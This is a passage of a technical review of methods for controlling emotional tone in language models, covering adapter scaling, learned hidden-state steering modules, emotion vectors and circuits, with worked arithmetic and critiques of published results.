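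Each of the twelve weights required its own rewriter. If each took 16 hours, as the main rewriters did, the comparison took 192 hours of computing, or eight days on one graphics processor.

A strength setting that the user can change after training takes much less compute to test than one fixed in training. *EmoMind*, which writes emotional captions from brain scans, has such a setting, w. Its captions followed the requested emotion better at w = 2 than at w = 0, but followed it less well again at w = 5. Testing these values required training only one rewriter and generating captions several times. However, another setting in the same system, the share of training examples in which the rewriter copies the plain caption, is fixed in training, like λ. A share of 0.4 worked best. With no copying, the style overwhelmed the content, and at 0.6 the emotion became weaker.

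It is also possible to scale the result of training itself. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues that express a personality trait, such as high agreeableness. They subtracted the original weights from the new ones and added the difference back at different strengths:

weights = original weights + k · (fine-tuned weights − original weights)

Setting k = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Across 20 values of k from 0.1 to 2.0, the model's score on a personality questionnaire correlated with k at more than 0.9. With one set of weights for high agreeableness and another for low, the score ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. The models' ability to follow instructions stayed stable for single traits but declined when several traits were combined and their strengths added up to more than 2.

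The same calculation is easy with low-rank adapters because the difference between the weights is BA, which a program could multiply by k when it loads the rewriter. But an emotional rewriter's adapters also contain what it learned about keeping numbers. At k = 0.5 the rewriter would be halfway back to the untrained Llama, which kept all numbers and quantity words in only 73% of its rewrites, so turning down the emotion might also damage the content. Sun and colleagues tested personality in free answers, where there was no original text to preserve.

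## Training a module that shifts hidden states toward an emotion

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained small modules that change a model's tone without retraining the model. The modules read its hidden states while it runs and shift them toward a chosen emotion. Each module works inside an *emotion subspace* of a few dozen directions in hidden-state space.

### Finding the emotion subspace

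The subspace comes from the eleven-tone rewrites of Wikipedia passages in *Reading with Intent*. Reichman and colleagues ran these texts through the model and averaged the hidden states of all tokens in a text, which gives one list of 4,096 numbers per text for Llama 3.1-8B. They stacked the lists into a table X with one row per text, subtracted the average row, and applied *singular value decomposition* (SVD), a standard way of splitting a table into three:

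X − average row = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are directions at right angles to each other, ordered from most to least variation among the texts. The first few dozen columns form the subspace, and each layer has its own subspace.

Because the same passages appear in different tones, topics are roughly balanced across emotions, so the angry texts aren't mostly about war. But a passage about chess still differs from one about volcanoes, and SVD ranks directions by the amount of variation, whatever its cause. Subtracting each passage's own average across its versions would isolate the effect of tone better than subtracting one overall average.

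The size of the subspace adds to this concern. The main experiments use 40 dimensions, but the average positions of the eleven tones and neutral span at most eleven, just as two points span a line. At least 29 dimensions must therefore describe something other than differences between these averages, such as topic, length or variation within an emotion.

### What the directions represent

Reichman and colleagues interpreted the first four directions in Llama 3.1-8B by looking at the emotions near each end.

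| Direction | One end | Other end | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Happiness, surprise, excitement | Anger, fear | Valence |
| 2 | Fear, sadness | Happiness, surprise | Lack of control (low dominance) |
| 3 | Excitement, happiness, envy | Anger, fear | Approach or avoidance |
| 4 | Surprise, fear | Happiness, neutral | Arousal |

Happiness is at one end and fear at the other in each of the first three directions, so the interpretations of these directions depend on where a few other emotions fall. The order of the emotions is at least stable, with rankings from different layers correlating at 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80 on average for the three directions.

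Other studies also find valence most consistently. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, derived vectors for 171 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 27B from 205,200 short stories written by Claude. The first direction correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72, and this held across layers and for smaller sets of emotions. The second correlated with arousal at 0.67, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) also reports a main axis from negative to positive emotions.

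Some of this structure comes from the words themselves. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer. So an "emotion direction" may partly measure whether a text contains words like "lonely" or "delighted". This isn't a major drawback for rewriting, where such words are wanted.

Emotion may need more than a few dimensions. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that the differences between 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B were spread over about 17 dimensions, close to the maximum of 19. Their measure of distance may explain part of this. They defined the distance between two emotions as a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart, which averaged more than 0.9 for Gemma. When accuracy is near its maximum for almost every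 pair, all the emotions appear about equally far apart, and placing that many points at equal distances takes many dimensions.

Reichman and colleagues tested whether a subspace derived from synthetic text also fits human writing, using eight collections in English and five other languages, including Reddit comments, news headlines and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average hidden state for an emotion pointed in a similar direction in synthetic and human text, with mean cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.94 depending on the model. The distances between texts matched less well. A simple classifier inside the subspace recognized 39% to 47% of the emotions on average. On the tweets in one collection, EmoEvent, its accuracy was only 11% in four of the five models tested, the same as guessing among nine labels.

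The fit was especially poor on GSM8K, whose exercises Dokme and colleagues later rewrote. Reichman and colleagues included these exercises as a control that they expected to align badly. The average distortion, a ratio of distances that would ideally be 1, was 29. Because the exercises were neutral, this result doesn't show how well emotional exercises would fit, but it gives little reason to assume that a module built for tweets and stories would work on them.

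### How the module changes a hidden state

Reichman and colleagues first select the layers where the module will act. At each layer, they add the target emotion's average direction to the hidden states of texts that already have that emotion and measure whether these states become easier to distinguish from all others. They select the layer if the improvement exceeds a fixed threshold.

At every selected layer, the module does the following:

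1. It projects the hidden state h onto the subspace, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 40.
2. It passes the 40 numbers through a one-layer neural network f, which computes a shift. The network includes a GELU, a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.
3. It converts the shift back into 4,096 numbers and adds them to the hidden state.

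In one line:

new hidden state = h + V · f(Vᵀh)

Here V contains only the 40 directions of the subspace. For example, if the hidden state is (1, 2, 5) and the subspace has the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. If the network then outputs a shift of −3, the module adds −3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.8, −2.4, 0), and the new hidden state is (−0.8, −0.4, 5). The third number stays the same because the subspace's only direction has a 0 in that position.

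That protection applies only at the layer itself, since later layers read the whole hidden state. If the 40 directions also contain some information about topic, the module can change that information directly.

The module can shift each hidden state differently, unlike the fixed emotion vectors in the next section, which make the same change to every state. But each emotion needs its own trained module, and Reichman and colleagues don't describe a way to adjust its strength. The modules are very small. If the network is a single 40-by-40 table of weights plus a bias for each output, it has 1,640 trainable numbers, compared with about 6.8 million in the TEMPER rewriter's adapters.

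### The two losses

During training, the model reads a text and a prompt asking for its emotion. The module has to make the model answer with the target emotion, whatever the text expresses, without changing the hidden states too much:

L_total = L_token + L_sem

The first part, L_token, rewards the right answer. It combines cross-entropy, with extra weight on the emotion words, and a margin loss:

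L_token = L_CE + λ · L_margin

L_margin = max(0, m₁ − (ln p_target − ln p_synonym)) + max(0, m₂ − (ln p_synonym − ln p_other))

With m₁ = 0.5, the target word must be at least e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable as its synonym. With m₂ = 10, the synonym must be at least e^10 ≈ 22,000 times as probable as any other emotion. If the target is "sad" and the model gives "unhappy" a probability of 0.2, the loss reaches zero only when "sad" has a probability of at least 0.33 and "angry" has less than about 0.00001.

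This margin is far larger than needed to change the model's answer, since the model picks the most probable word even if its lead is small. Many texts also express more than one emotion, and a model that reads them well should spread its probability among those emotions. The margin instead trains it toward near-total confidence in an emotion that the text usually doesn't express.

The second part, L_sem, is meant to preserve the meaning. It compares the final-layer hidden states before and after steering, here called a and b:

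L_sem = (1 − cos(a, b)) + γ · ‖a − b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

The first term measures the change of direction. The second measures the distance between the two states relative to their lengths, and γ sets how much it counts. Suppose steering moves a state from (3, 4) to (4, 3), and γ = 1:

- The cosine is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the first term is 0.04.
- The distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, and the lengths add up to 10, so the second term is 0.14.

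The loss is about 0.18. The average loss for Llama on English text is 0.22, which corresponds to a turn of about 19 degrees (a cosine of 0.945) if γ is 1 and the length of the state doesn't change. Reichman and colleagues don't report γ or λ, so the true angle could be different.

There is no obvious L_sem threshold below which the meaning is preserved. Hidden states may be as insensitive to negation as sentence embeddings are, so comparing 0.22 with the L_sem between a text and its negation would make it easier to judge.

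L_sem also penalizes the change of emotion itself, because it compares the whole hidden states. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, use a measure that avoids this. They remove the emotion subspace first,

H_out = (I − VVᵀ)(H − μ)

where μ is the layer's average hidden state, and then compare emotional versions of the same passage by what is left. They used this as a training penalty for models that answer questions about a text. With models trained on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, the penalty improved results by about 3% on average over the same training without it. In a steering module, the same projection would leave the module free to change the emotion and penalize only side effects. Its weakness is that any content inside the subspace would escape the penalty.

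### Results by model and language

Reichman and colleagues steered Llama 3.1-8B, OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Ministral from Mistral. They measured how often the model's most probable label was the target emotion, averaged over nine targets. L_sem is in brackets.

| Model | English | Other languages | Hindi alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9% → 83% (0.22) | 8% → 84% (0.20) | 7% → 67% (0.21) |
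| OLMo 2 | 11% → 91% (0.06) | 11% → 86% (0.06) | 11% → 66% (0.06) |
| Ministral | 10% → 91% (0.10) | 11% → 79% (0.09) | 11% → 46% (0.08) |

The starting values are low because a model gives each text only one label, so its rates for the nine targets add up to at most 100% and average at most 11%. The final values are more informative, and they are high for most combinations of model and language.

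*Emotions Where Art Thou* claims especially strong control over basic emotions, but the opposite is true for Llama on English text. After steering, the six basic emotions average 78%, with anger at only 58%, while envy and excitement average 91%. In the other two models, the basic emotions average slightly higher than envy and excitement.

Results were weakest in Hindi. On the Hindi stories, Llama reached 33% for fear and 20% for surprise, and Ministral reached 10% for both happiness and excitement. Reichman and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small amount of Hindi in the models' training data. German drama, which they also expected to be difficult, scored much higher, with final averages of 86% to 92%.

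Llama also failed on some English text. On the Reddit comments of GoEmotions, steering toward surprise reached 40%, while steering toward fear left the share of comments labeled "fear" at 8%. L_sem for fear was 0.26, as high as for any emotion and collection, so the module had changed the hidden states without changing the answer. On the same comments, Ministral reached 98% for fear and OLMo 2 reached 78%, so the comments alone can't explain the failure.

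### Unstable ablations

To find out which parts of the method matter, Reichman and colleagues changed one setting at a time and retrained the module. They did this for one case that had worked well, one that had worked moderately well and one that had worked poorly. The table gives the percentage of texts that received the target label in some of these runs.

| Version | Sadness, French children's texts | Anger, English tweets | Fear, Hindi stories |
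|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.4 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Main settings (40 dimensions, m₁ = 0.5, m₂ = 10) | 99.7 | 42.7 | 32.7 |
| 1 dimension | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 dimensions | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 dimensions | 30.8 | 17.6 | 22.2 |
| 20 dimensions | 93.2 | 99.1 | 81.3 |
| 25 dimensions | 84.8 | 96.0 | 6.3 |
| m₁ = 0.75 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 22.2 |
| m₂ = 1 | 31.2 | 29.3 | 4.0 |
| m₂ = 20 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
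| No GELU | 25.9 | 11.0 | 1.3 |
| No margin loss | 23.9 | 13.3 | 0.6 |
| No L_sem | 30.2 | 88.9 | 100 |
| L_sem without the distance term | 100 | 97.7 | 100 |
| Steering at all layers | 66.1 | 64.9 | 12.9 |

The results vary erratically with subspace size. Reichman and colleagues recommend 20 dimensions as the most stable choice, but success in the Hindi case drops to 22.2% at 15 dimensions and 6.3% at 25. Two dimensions do better than 20 in all three cases, but they dismiss that setting as probably fragile. It may be, but 20 may be fragile too. Each setting has only one reported result per case, so chance differences between training runs could explain much of this variation.

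A large margin between emotions (m₂) seems to help. Scores generally rise with it, apart from a dip for anger at the main setting of 10. At 20, the best value tested, the synonym has to be about 485 million times as probable as any alternative. The smaller margin, m₁, has no clear effect. Reichman and colleagues prefer 0.75, although it gave the lowest score of the five tested values for the Hindi stories.

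Removing the GELU or the margin loss lowers the scores in all three cases. The failure without the GELU is surprising because a linear module with a bias could still learn to add the same vector to every text, and fixed vectors have shifted emotion in other experiments. The training may not have found that solution.

The effect of L_sem is the hardest to explain. Reichman and colleagues describe a collapse when they remove it, but only the sadness score falls, while the other two rise sharply. A rise would be expected, because L_sem no longer constrains the module. Removing only the distance term improves all three scores. For these ablations, they report only the labels, not how far the hidden states moved. The results therefore can't show whether a better score came with a loss of meaning, the trade-off L_sem is supposed to control.

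Steering only selected layers works better than steering all layers for sadness and fear but worse for anger, so the benefit of selecting layers is also uncertain.

The recommended settings are 20 dimensions, m₁ = 0.75 and m₂ = 20, but the main results use 40, 0.5 and 10. The success rates after steering in the main results match the second row of the table, so the headline figure of 83% comes from settings that did worse in the later tests. The recommended settings might raise it, but Reichman and colleagues chose them on three of the same combinations of emotion and text that they use for evaluation, and they don't report a run with all three changes together. A fair test would need new texts and several training runs per setting.

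### From labels to rewrites

All of these scores count the label that the steered model itself gives to a text, which is what the module was trained to change. The module could succeed by making the word "sad" a more likely answer, with little effect on how the model understands the text or would rewrite it. The OLMo 2 results are consistent with this, since the model's answers change almost completely at an L_sem of 0.06, a turn of only about 6 degrees under the same assumptions as before.

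The labels aren't very reliable without steering either. Llama labelled 1% of English texts as neutral and almost none as disgusted, envious or excited. In a separate test by Choi and Weber, Gemma-2-9B chose the correct label for about 19% of GoEmotions comments and Mistral-7B for about 14%, though from a much longer list.

Reichman and colleagues say they want to control the model's internal *perception* of emotion, and the model's own label is a reasonable measure of that. But rewriting requires the model to *express* the emotion. The two could conflict, because a model that already perceives a plain exercise as sad may change it less.

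The paper prints three rewrites produced with the steering method, and all three change the content.

- **A tweet, steered toward anger.** The writer waits in a longer line than usual and says "i didnt feel impatient" about the delay. In the rewrite, the writer is "still trying to contain my frustration" and complains that an explanation is "just not good enough". The rewrite reverses what the writer reported feeling.
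- **A Reddit comment, steered toward happiness.** "Is that seriously the story?" becomes "Is that seriously the most amazing story?" The original questions whether the story is true. The new version asks how good it is.
- **A French sentence, steered toward fear.** "Je savais que je prenais des risques" means "I knew that I was taking risks". The rewrite replaces "Je savais" with "Je crains", "I fear", and leaves the rest alone. This turns knowledge into worry and is also ungrammatical, because French would normally use an infinitive here, as in "Je crains d'avoir pris des risques".

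These texts are difficult because the writer's attitude is part of what they report. An exercise about chocolate bars doesn't have that problem, but rewriting it could drop or change its numbers, and none of the experiments tests for this.

Three examples are too few to establish an error rate, and Reichman and colleagues report no human ratings, fluency scores or content checks for the rewrites. They also don't give the instruction used or show the unsteered model's response to it. The angry tweet looks much like what prompting alone might produce, so it is hard to tell how much of the anger came from the module.

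## Making an emotion vector and adding it during generation

An emotion vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to the model's hidden states while the model writes. Unlike the module in the previous section, it usually needs no training. Making one requires only a set of texts that differ in emotion and one pass of each text through the model.

### The basic recipe

1. Collect pairs of texts with the same content, one neutral and one sad.
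2. Run each text through the model and average the hidden states of its tokens at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the neutral average from the sad one in each pair, then average these differences over all pairs.
4. Divide the result by its length. This gives a vector v of length 1.
5. While the model writes, replace the hidden state h at each token with h + αv.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic:

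| | Neutral | Sad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2, 1) | (4, 6) | (2, 5) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 3) | (9, 6) | (4, 3) |
| Average | (3.5, 2) | (6.5, 6) | (3, 4) |

The length of (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 2, the hidden state (1, 0) becomes (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6).

The pairs matter because content also changes the hidden states. The hidden states of the two neutral texts differ by (3, 2), almost as much as the sadness adds. Subtracting the first neutral text's hidden state from the second sad text's would give (7, 5), which mixes sadness with a change of topic.

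### Which texts to compare

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, built on earlier work by Turner and colleagues, who had steered models with the difference between the hidden states for two opposite prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Konen and colleagues extended this idea to whole categories of labelled sentences, without matching the sentences in pairs. For emotion they took about 5,000 labelled Reddit comments and calculated

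v = average state of the sad comments − average state of all other comments

They also tried an older method, which searches for a vector that makes the model produce one particular sentence. On the emotion data, this produced 89 usable vectors in around 100 hours of computing. Recording hidden states took at most eight hours per dataset and covered every sentence, and the resulting vectors steered the model more strongly. Diallo and colleagues later used vectors made from recorded hidden states in their study with human raters.

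An emotion vector made from unpaired texts can also add the texts' topic to the output. Konen and colleagues made a vector for positive sentiment from restaurant reviews, then asked the steered model about a typical family's day in 1980. The answer described a day "filled with great food" and went through breakfast, lunch and dinner.

In *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) had the model answer 500 questions, 100 for each of five emotions, once neutrally and once with the emotion. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each answer, then followed the recipe above without the scaling. The length of their vectors therefore depends on how well a model follows the request for emotion. MiniCPM, a small model that followed it poorly, produced short vectors with a weak effect.

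A third source is stories. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's hidden states starting at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated court testimony, made 23 vectors for Llama 3.1-8B in a similar way, using 125 stories per emotion. The stories could not contain the emotion's name or a direct synonym, so that the vector for sadness, for example, would represent more than the word "sad".

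Both of these studies subtract the average over all emotions instead of a neutral text, as does *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In the two-number example, suppose that joyful texts differ from their neutral versions by (3, −4). The average of the two emotions is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4) for sadness and (0, −4) for joy. The first number, which both emotions share, becomes zero. It might have represented a side effect, such as longer sentences in emotional texts, or the general difference between emotional and neutral writing. Removing a side effect would help a rewriter, but removing the general emotional tone could weaken its rewrites of neutral texts.

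Papers also scale the vector differently, so their values of α aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues multiply their unit vector by α and by the root mean square of the hidden state's numbers. Their model's hidden states have 3,072 numbers each, so α = 8 adds 8/√3072, or about 14%, of the state's length at each layer. Sofroniew and colleagues express strength as a share of the average length, so their 0.5 adds half the average length, a much larger change than Wang and colleagues' 8.

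### Classifier weights and sparse autoencoders

A vector can also come from a classifier. Choi and Weber trained classifiers to tell joy from anger in the hidden states of Llama-3-70B and used the classifiers' weights, scaled to unit length, as steering directions. They then asked the model to "Write one sentence." Three people rated 20 sentences for each direction from 1 to 10:

| Direction | Valence | Coherence |
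|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.88 | 8.68 |
| Anger | 1.07 | 2.47 |

The tone changed as intended, but the angry sentences were barely intelligible. Fewer than half of their words were recognizable English, and about 40% of the recognizable ones were expletives. A second version went from the starting emotion to neutral and then to the target, but its angry sentences were no more coherent.

A classifier's weights differ from the average difference because they are chosen to separate two groups, so they tend to be larger for numbers that vary little within each group. Suppose sad and neutral texts differ by (3, 4) on average, and the variance within each group is 1 for the first number and 16 for the second. One standard linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, giving weights of (3, 0.25). Steering with these weights would shift the first number and leave the second nearly unchanged,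 a combination that may be rare in real sad text. Choi and Weber used a different classifier, logistic regression, which has a similar tendency. This may have contributed to the garbled angry text, although the joyful text, produced using the same type of classifier, remained readable.

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from single words. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a few *features* out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten associated words, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for joy, and collected the features these words activated.

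With this method, researchers can inspect the features that make up a vector and remove irrelevant ones, such as a feature for food. But the features aren't necessarily specific to emotion. The 26 English word lists together activated 8,249 features in Gemma2-9B, about half of those available. Wu and colleagues built their steering vectors from much smaller sets of features.

### EmoVec

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* presents EmoVec, a method that adds two cleaning steps to paired answers. It covers Ekman's six emotions plus anticipation and trust.

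A language model first writes scenarios that call for an emotion without naming it. In one, your partner has spent much of the emergency fund without asking, and the question is how you feel. The model to be steered answers each scenario twice, once neutrally and once with the emotion. A judge model scores both answers, and only high-scoring pairs are kept. Each emotion has 160 scenarios, half for making the vector and half for testing it.

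The neutral prompt specifies "factual, objective, and concise statements only", and the emotional one specifies figurative language. The difference between the two answers probably includes length and imagery as well as emotion.

The paper then gives these steps:

1. For each scenario, calculate the shift from the neutral answer to the emotional one.
2. Subtract the emotion's average shift from each of its shifts.
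3. Put the results for all emotions together, find the few directions in which they vary most (the top *principal components*), and remove those directions.
4. For each emotion, use the first principal component of what remains as the vector.

Step 2 seems to remove the emotion direction the method is meant to find. In the earlier example, the two shifts toward sadness were (2, 5) and (4, 3). Subtracting their average, (3, 4), leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The first principal component of these is (0.71, −0.71), which describes how the two scenarios differ and is almost at right angles to the sadness direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing even one component in step 3 would leave nothing.

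The same happens with any number of scenarios. If every shift is the sum of a common emotional part s and a part nₜ specific to the scenario, then

(s + nₜ) − (s + average n) = nₜ − average n

and s cancels. Some of the emotion can survive if certain answers are sadder than others, because the shifts then vary along s. But the paper itself describes what is left after step 2 as noise from the scenarios.

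Another problem with step 4 is that a principal component has no sign, since (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) describe the same line. Even if the line did represent sadness, the formula wouldn't determine which direction makes the text sadder.

The published results suggest that the actual calculation differed from the printed formulas. A plot of the cleaned shifts shows a separate cluster for each emotion, running from negative to positive. The printed formulas couldn't produce this plot, because they make each emotion's cleaned shifts average zero, which would give all the clusters the same center. Steering also raised the emotion scores in nearly every test, which is unlikely for vectors made of noise with arbitrary signs. The appendices don't describe another way of centering or a rule for choosing the sign, so the formulas aren't enough to reproduce the method.

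Step 2 may have subtracted the average over all emotions, but step 3 would still be risky, because the strongest differences among the shifts would then probably include the difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this risk by removing only components found in emotionally neutral transcripts. They keep the average for each emotion, so the vector's sign is clear, and their main findings also hold without this removal. Anyone building a vector from paired texts could likewise keep the average shift, remove components found in neutral text if necessary, and scale the result.

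EmoVec adds its vector at the last layer, after which the model only has to convert the hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Apart from a rescaling, the score of a token w changes by

α · (v · u_w)

where u_w is the list of numbers the model uses to score that token. This amounts to a roughly fixed bonus for certain words at every position. If "lonely" gets a bonus of 3 and other words get none, its odds rise by a factor of e³ ≈ 20. A probability of 0.001 becomes about 0.02. Where the model is nearly certain of "5000", "lonely" starts from so low a probability that the bonus hardly matters. Steering at the last layer may therefore be fairly gentle on numbers at low strengths. But no later layer can adapt the push to the context, so the model gets the same encouragement to write "lonely" whether or not the word fits.

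EmoVec's last component is an *adapter*, a small two-layer network that sets the strength from the context:

new hidden state = h + (strength chosen by the adapter × length of h) · v

The adapter is meant to add a lot of emotion where the situation calls for it and little where it doesn't. On 500 mental health questions, it raised a judge's score for emotional richness from 58.3 to 69.7 out of 100 for Llama 3.1-8B, while the completeness score stayed at 76.2. This test compared the adapter with no steering, so it doesn't show whether a well-chosen fixed strength would have done as well. The adapter chooses one strength for the whole scenario, but a rewriter would benefit more from a strength that dropped to zero whenever the model was about to write a number.

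### From vectors to emotion circuits

Wang and colleagues tested their vectors on situations they hadn't used to make them. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 480 short descriptions of everyday events and steered its reactions toward each of six emotions. They applied the steering only at the last token before the reply, in layers 11 to 20. GPT-4o-mini rated the tone as matching the target in 91.22% of the replies. The rate was 67.7% for surprise and between 93% and 99.6% for the other five emotions.

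Wang and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the emotion. A *neuron* in a layer adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activity. Its contribution to sadness is therefore its activity times the overlap between its pattern and the sadness vector. For *attention heads*, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens, they switched off one head at a time and measured how much the emotion weakened.

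For each emotion, they combined the most important neurons and heads into a *circuit* of about 560 of the model's roughly 230,000 parts. Again at the last token before the reply, they changed only these parts instead of adding a vector to the whole hidden state. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, where the circuits needed twice the strength. The table compares both methods with a plain instruction to reply with the emotion.

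| Model | Instruction | Vector | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.96% | 91.22% | 99.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7% | 32.5% | 66.2% |

For Llama, nearly two-thirds of the circuits' gain over the vector came from surprise, where the success rate rose to 100%. The circuits beat a simple instruction by less than one percentage point. For Qwen, the circuits doubled the vector's success rate but still did much worse than the instruction, reaching only 18% for anger.

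The Qwen vectors worked for happiness and surprise but almost never for anger, sadness, fear or disgust. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model harder to steer toward negative emotions. Results from Dong and colleagues make this explanation less convincing. When they steered the same Qwen model toward anger with a vector at twice its extracted length, a classifier's average anger probability rose from 14% to 95%. They applied the vector at every layer and every token, so the earlier failure may have more to do with how Wang and colleagues applied their vectors than with the model.

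### Which layer to change

The studies choose very different layers:

| Study | Layers | Reason or related finding |
|---|---|---|
| Konen and colleagues | 18 to 20 of 33 | Worked best in a pilot test |
| Dong and colleagues | All | Carries the emotion through the whole model |
| Wang and colleagues | 11 to 20 of 28 | Emotions form clusters from layer 9 on |
| Choi and Weber | 3 of 80 | Classifier accuracy jumps most there |
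| *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* | Last | Classifiers read emotion best there |
| Wu and colleagues | 9 of 42 (Gemma), 7 of 32 (Llama) | The sparse autoencoder loses least information |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Middle layers for steering, about two-thirds up for most analyses | Layers around two-thirds up represent the emotion of upcoming words |

Several of these reasons concern the layers where a classifier can detect the emotion, which is different from where adding the vector changes the output most. Classifier accuracy also does little to narrow the choice of layer, because in tests by Konen and colleagues, classifiers could recognize sentiment almost perfectly from the third layer on.

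The evidence for the last layer is especially weak. EmoVec's appendix reports classifiers that distinguished social media posts by depressed people from other posts, which is a different task from telling eight emotions apart. Their accuracy levelled off over the final third of the model, so the last layer had no clear advantage. In the models Choi and Weber examined, emotions became easier to separate toward the middle layers and slightly harder at the end.

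Sofroniew and colleagues offer a better reason for adding the vector at a fairly deep layer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, early layers mostly represent the emotional tone of the current words, while later layers use the context to represent the emotion relevant to what comes next. When a user reports taking 8,000 mg of a painkiller instead of 1,000 mg, the measure of terror rises only in the later layers. Adding the vector in early layers might therefore change how the model reads a source text, while adding it later might more directly affect how the model writes the new one.

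Adding vectors at many layers makes the total strength hard to judge because their effects accumulate. Suppose sad text shifts the hidden state by a running total of 1 at the first layer, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. Adding each layer's full shift during generation gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, twice the shift from sad text, even before counting the effect on later layers' outputs. Choi and Weber got incoherent text whenever they steered a large share of the layers. Dong and colleagues steered all of them and got mostly readable answers at the original vector length, but some models repeated themselves when the vector was longer.

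None of this identifies one best layer for rewriting. A sensible starting point is a single layer between the middle and two-thirds of the way up the model. Rewrites from a few neighboring layers are then worth comparing, with the strength at each layer set to give about the same emotional intensity.

### Steering a rewrite instead of a reply

Almost all of these experiments steer free replies, where there is no original text to preserve. Konen and colleagues explicitly distinguish this task from rewriting. When they asked for an anecdote about a vacation, steering toward positive sentiment produced a story about a happy family trip to the beach, and steering toward negative sentiment produced one about racist abuse and a physical attack. Both stories answer the request, but neither could pass as a rewrite of the other.

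The fidelity measures in these papers reflect that freedom. Wang and colleagues score only the tone, and Dong and colleagues count an answer as on topic if it touches on some of the topics in the question. EmoVec's tests compare the steered reply with the model's own unsteered reply. This is closer to what a rewriter needs, but the unsteered reply scores perfectly because it is compared with itself. Two unsteered replies to the same question would also differ, so some of the loss attributed to steering may be random variation.

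Konen and colleagues asked 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and found that steering hardly changed the tone of the answers. They measured the answers' emotion but not their correctness, so the result doesn't show that steering preserves facts. A short factual answer also has little room for emotion, whereas rewriting an exercise about chocolate bars requires changing the tone of a sentence while keeping its facts.

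The older method, which searches for a vector for each sentence, has been used for rewriting. Its inventors found the vector that makes a model reproduce a restaurant review, added the difference between the vectors for positive and negative reviews, and got a similar sentence with the opposite sentiment. Every source text needs its own search, though, and Konen and colleagues used only sentences of up to 50 characters to keep the computing time manageable.

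For a rewriter, the basic recipe needs a few changes:

- **Make the vector from rewrites.** Give the model the same exercise and instruction each time, followed once by a neutral paraphrase and once by a sad version, and average only over the tokens of the new text. The numbers and the question then appear on both sides and largely cancel out.
- **Check the sad versions for shared errors.** Anything they have in common ends up in the vector. If they often move the exercise into the past, like the boxes that Maddison "once had" full, the vector will push toward the past tense as well as toward sadness.
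- **Leave the source text alone.** Choi and Weber change the hidden states of every token, including those of the prompt. In a rewriting task this would alter the model's representation of the very numbers it has to copy. The program can start with the last token before the rewrite instead.

Changing only that last token, as Wang and colleagues did, is the most cautious option. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion measured just before a reply correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in its first 20 tokens, so this position seems to influence the tone of what follows. But the replies in these tests were short, and the effect might fade before the end of a longer rewrite.

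## Setting the steering strength

Changing the steering strength α requires no retraining, so comparing several values is easy. But a higher value doesn't necessarily make the text sadder, because each word's probability also depends on the scores of all the other words.

### Why more is not simply stronger

Suppose a model is filling the gap in "in one ___ day" and chooses among "single", "lonely" and "sorrowful". Their scores before softmax, called *logits*, are 4, 1 and 0. For each unit of α, the sadness vector adds 0 to the first, 1 to the second and 1.5 to the third:

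probability of a word = e^(logit + gain × α) / (sum of the same expression over all words)

The last row of the table is for a different gap, where the number of bars belongs. In that gap, "5000" has a logit of 10 and no gain, and it competes with the same two sad words.

| Word | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "single" | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| "lonely" | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
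| "sorrowful" | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| "5000", in its own place | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

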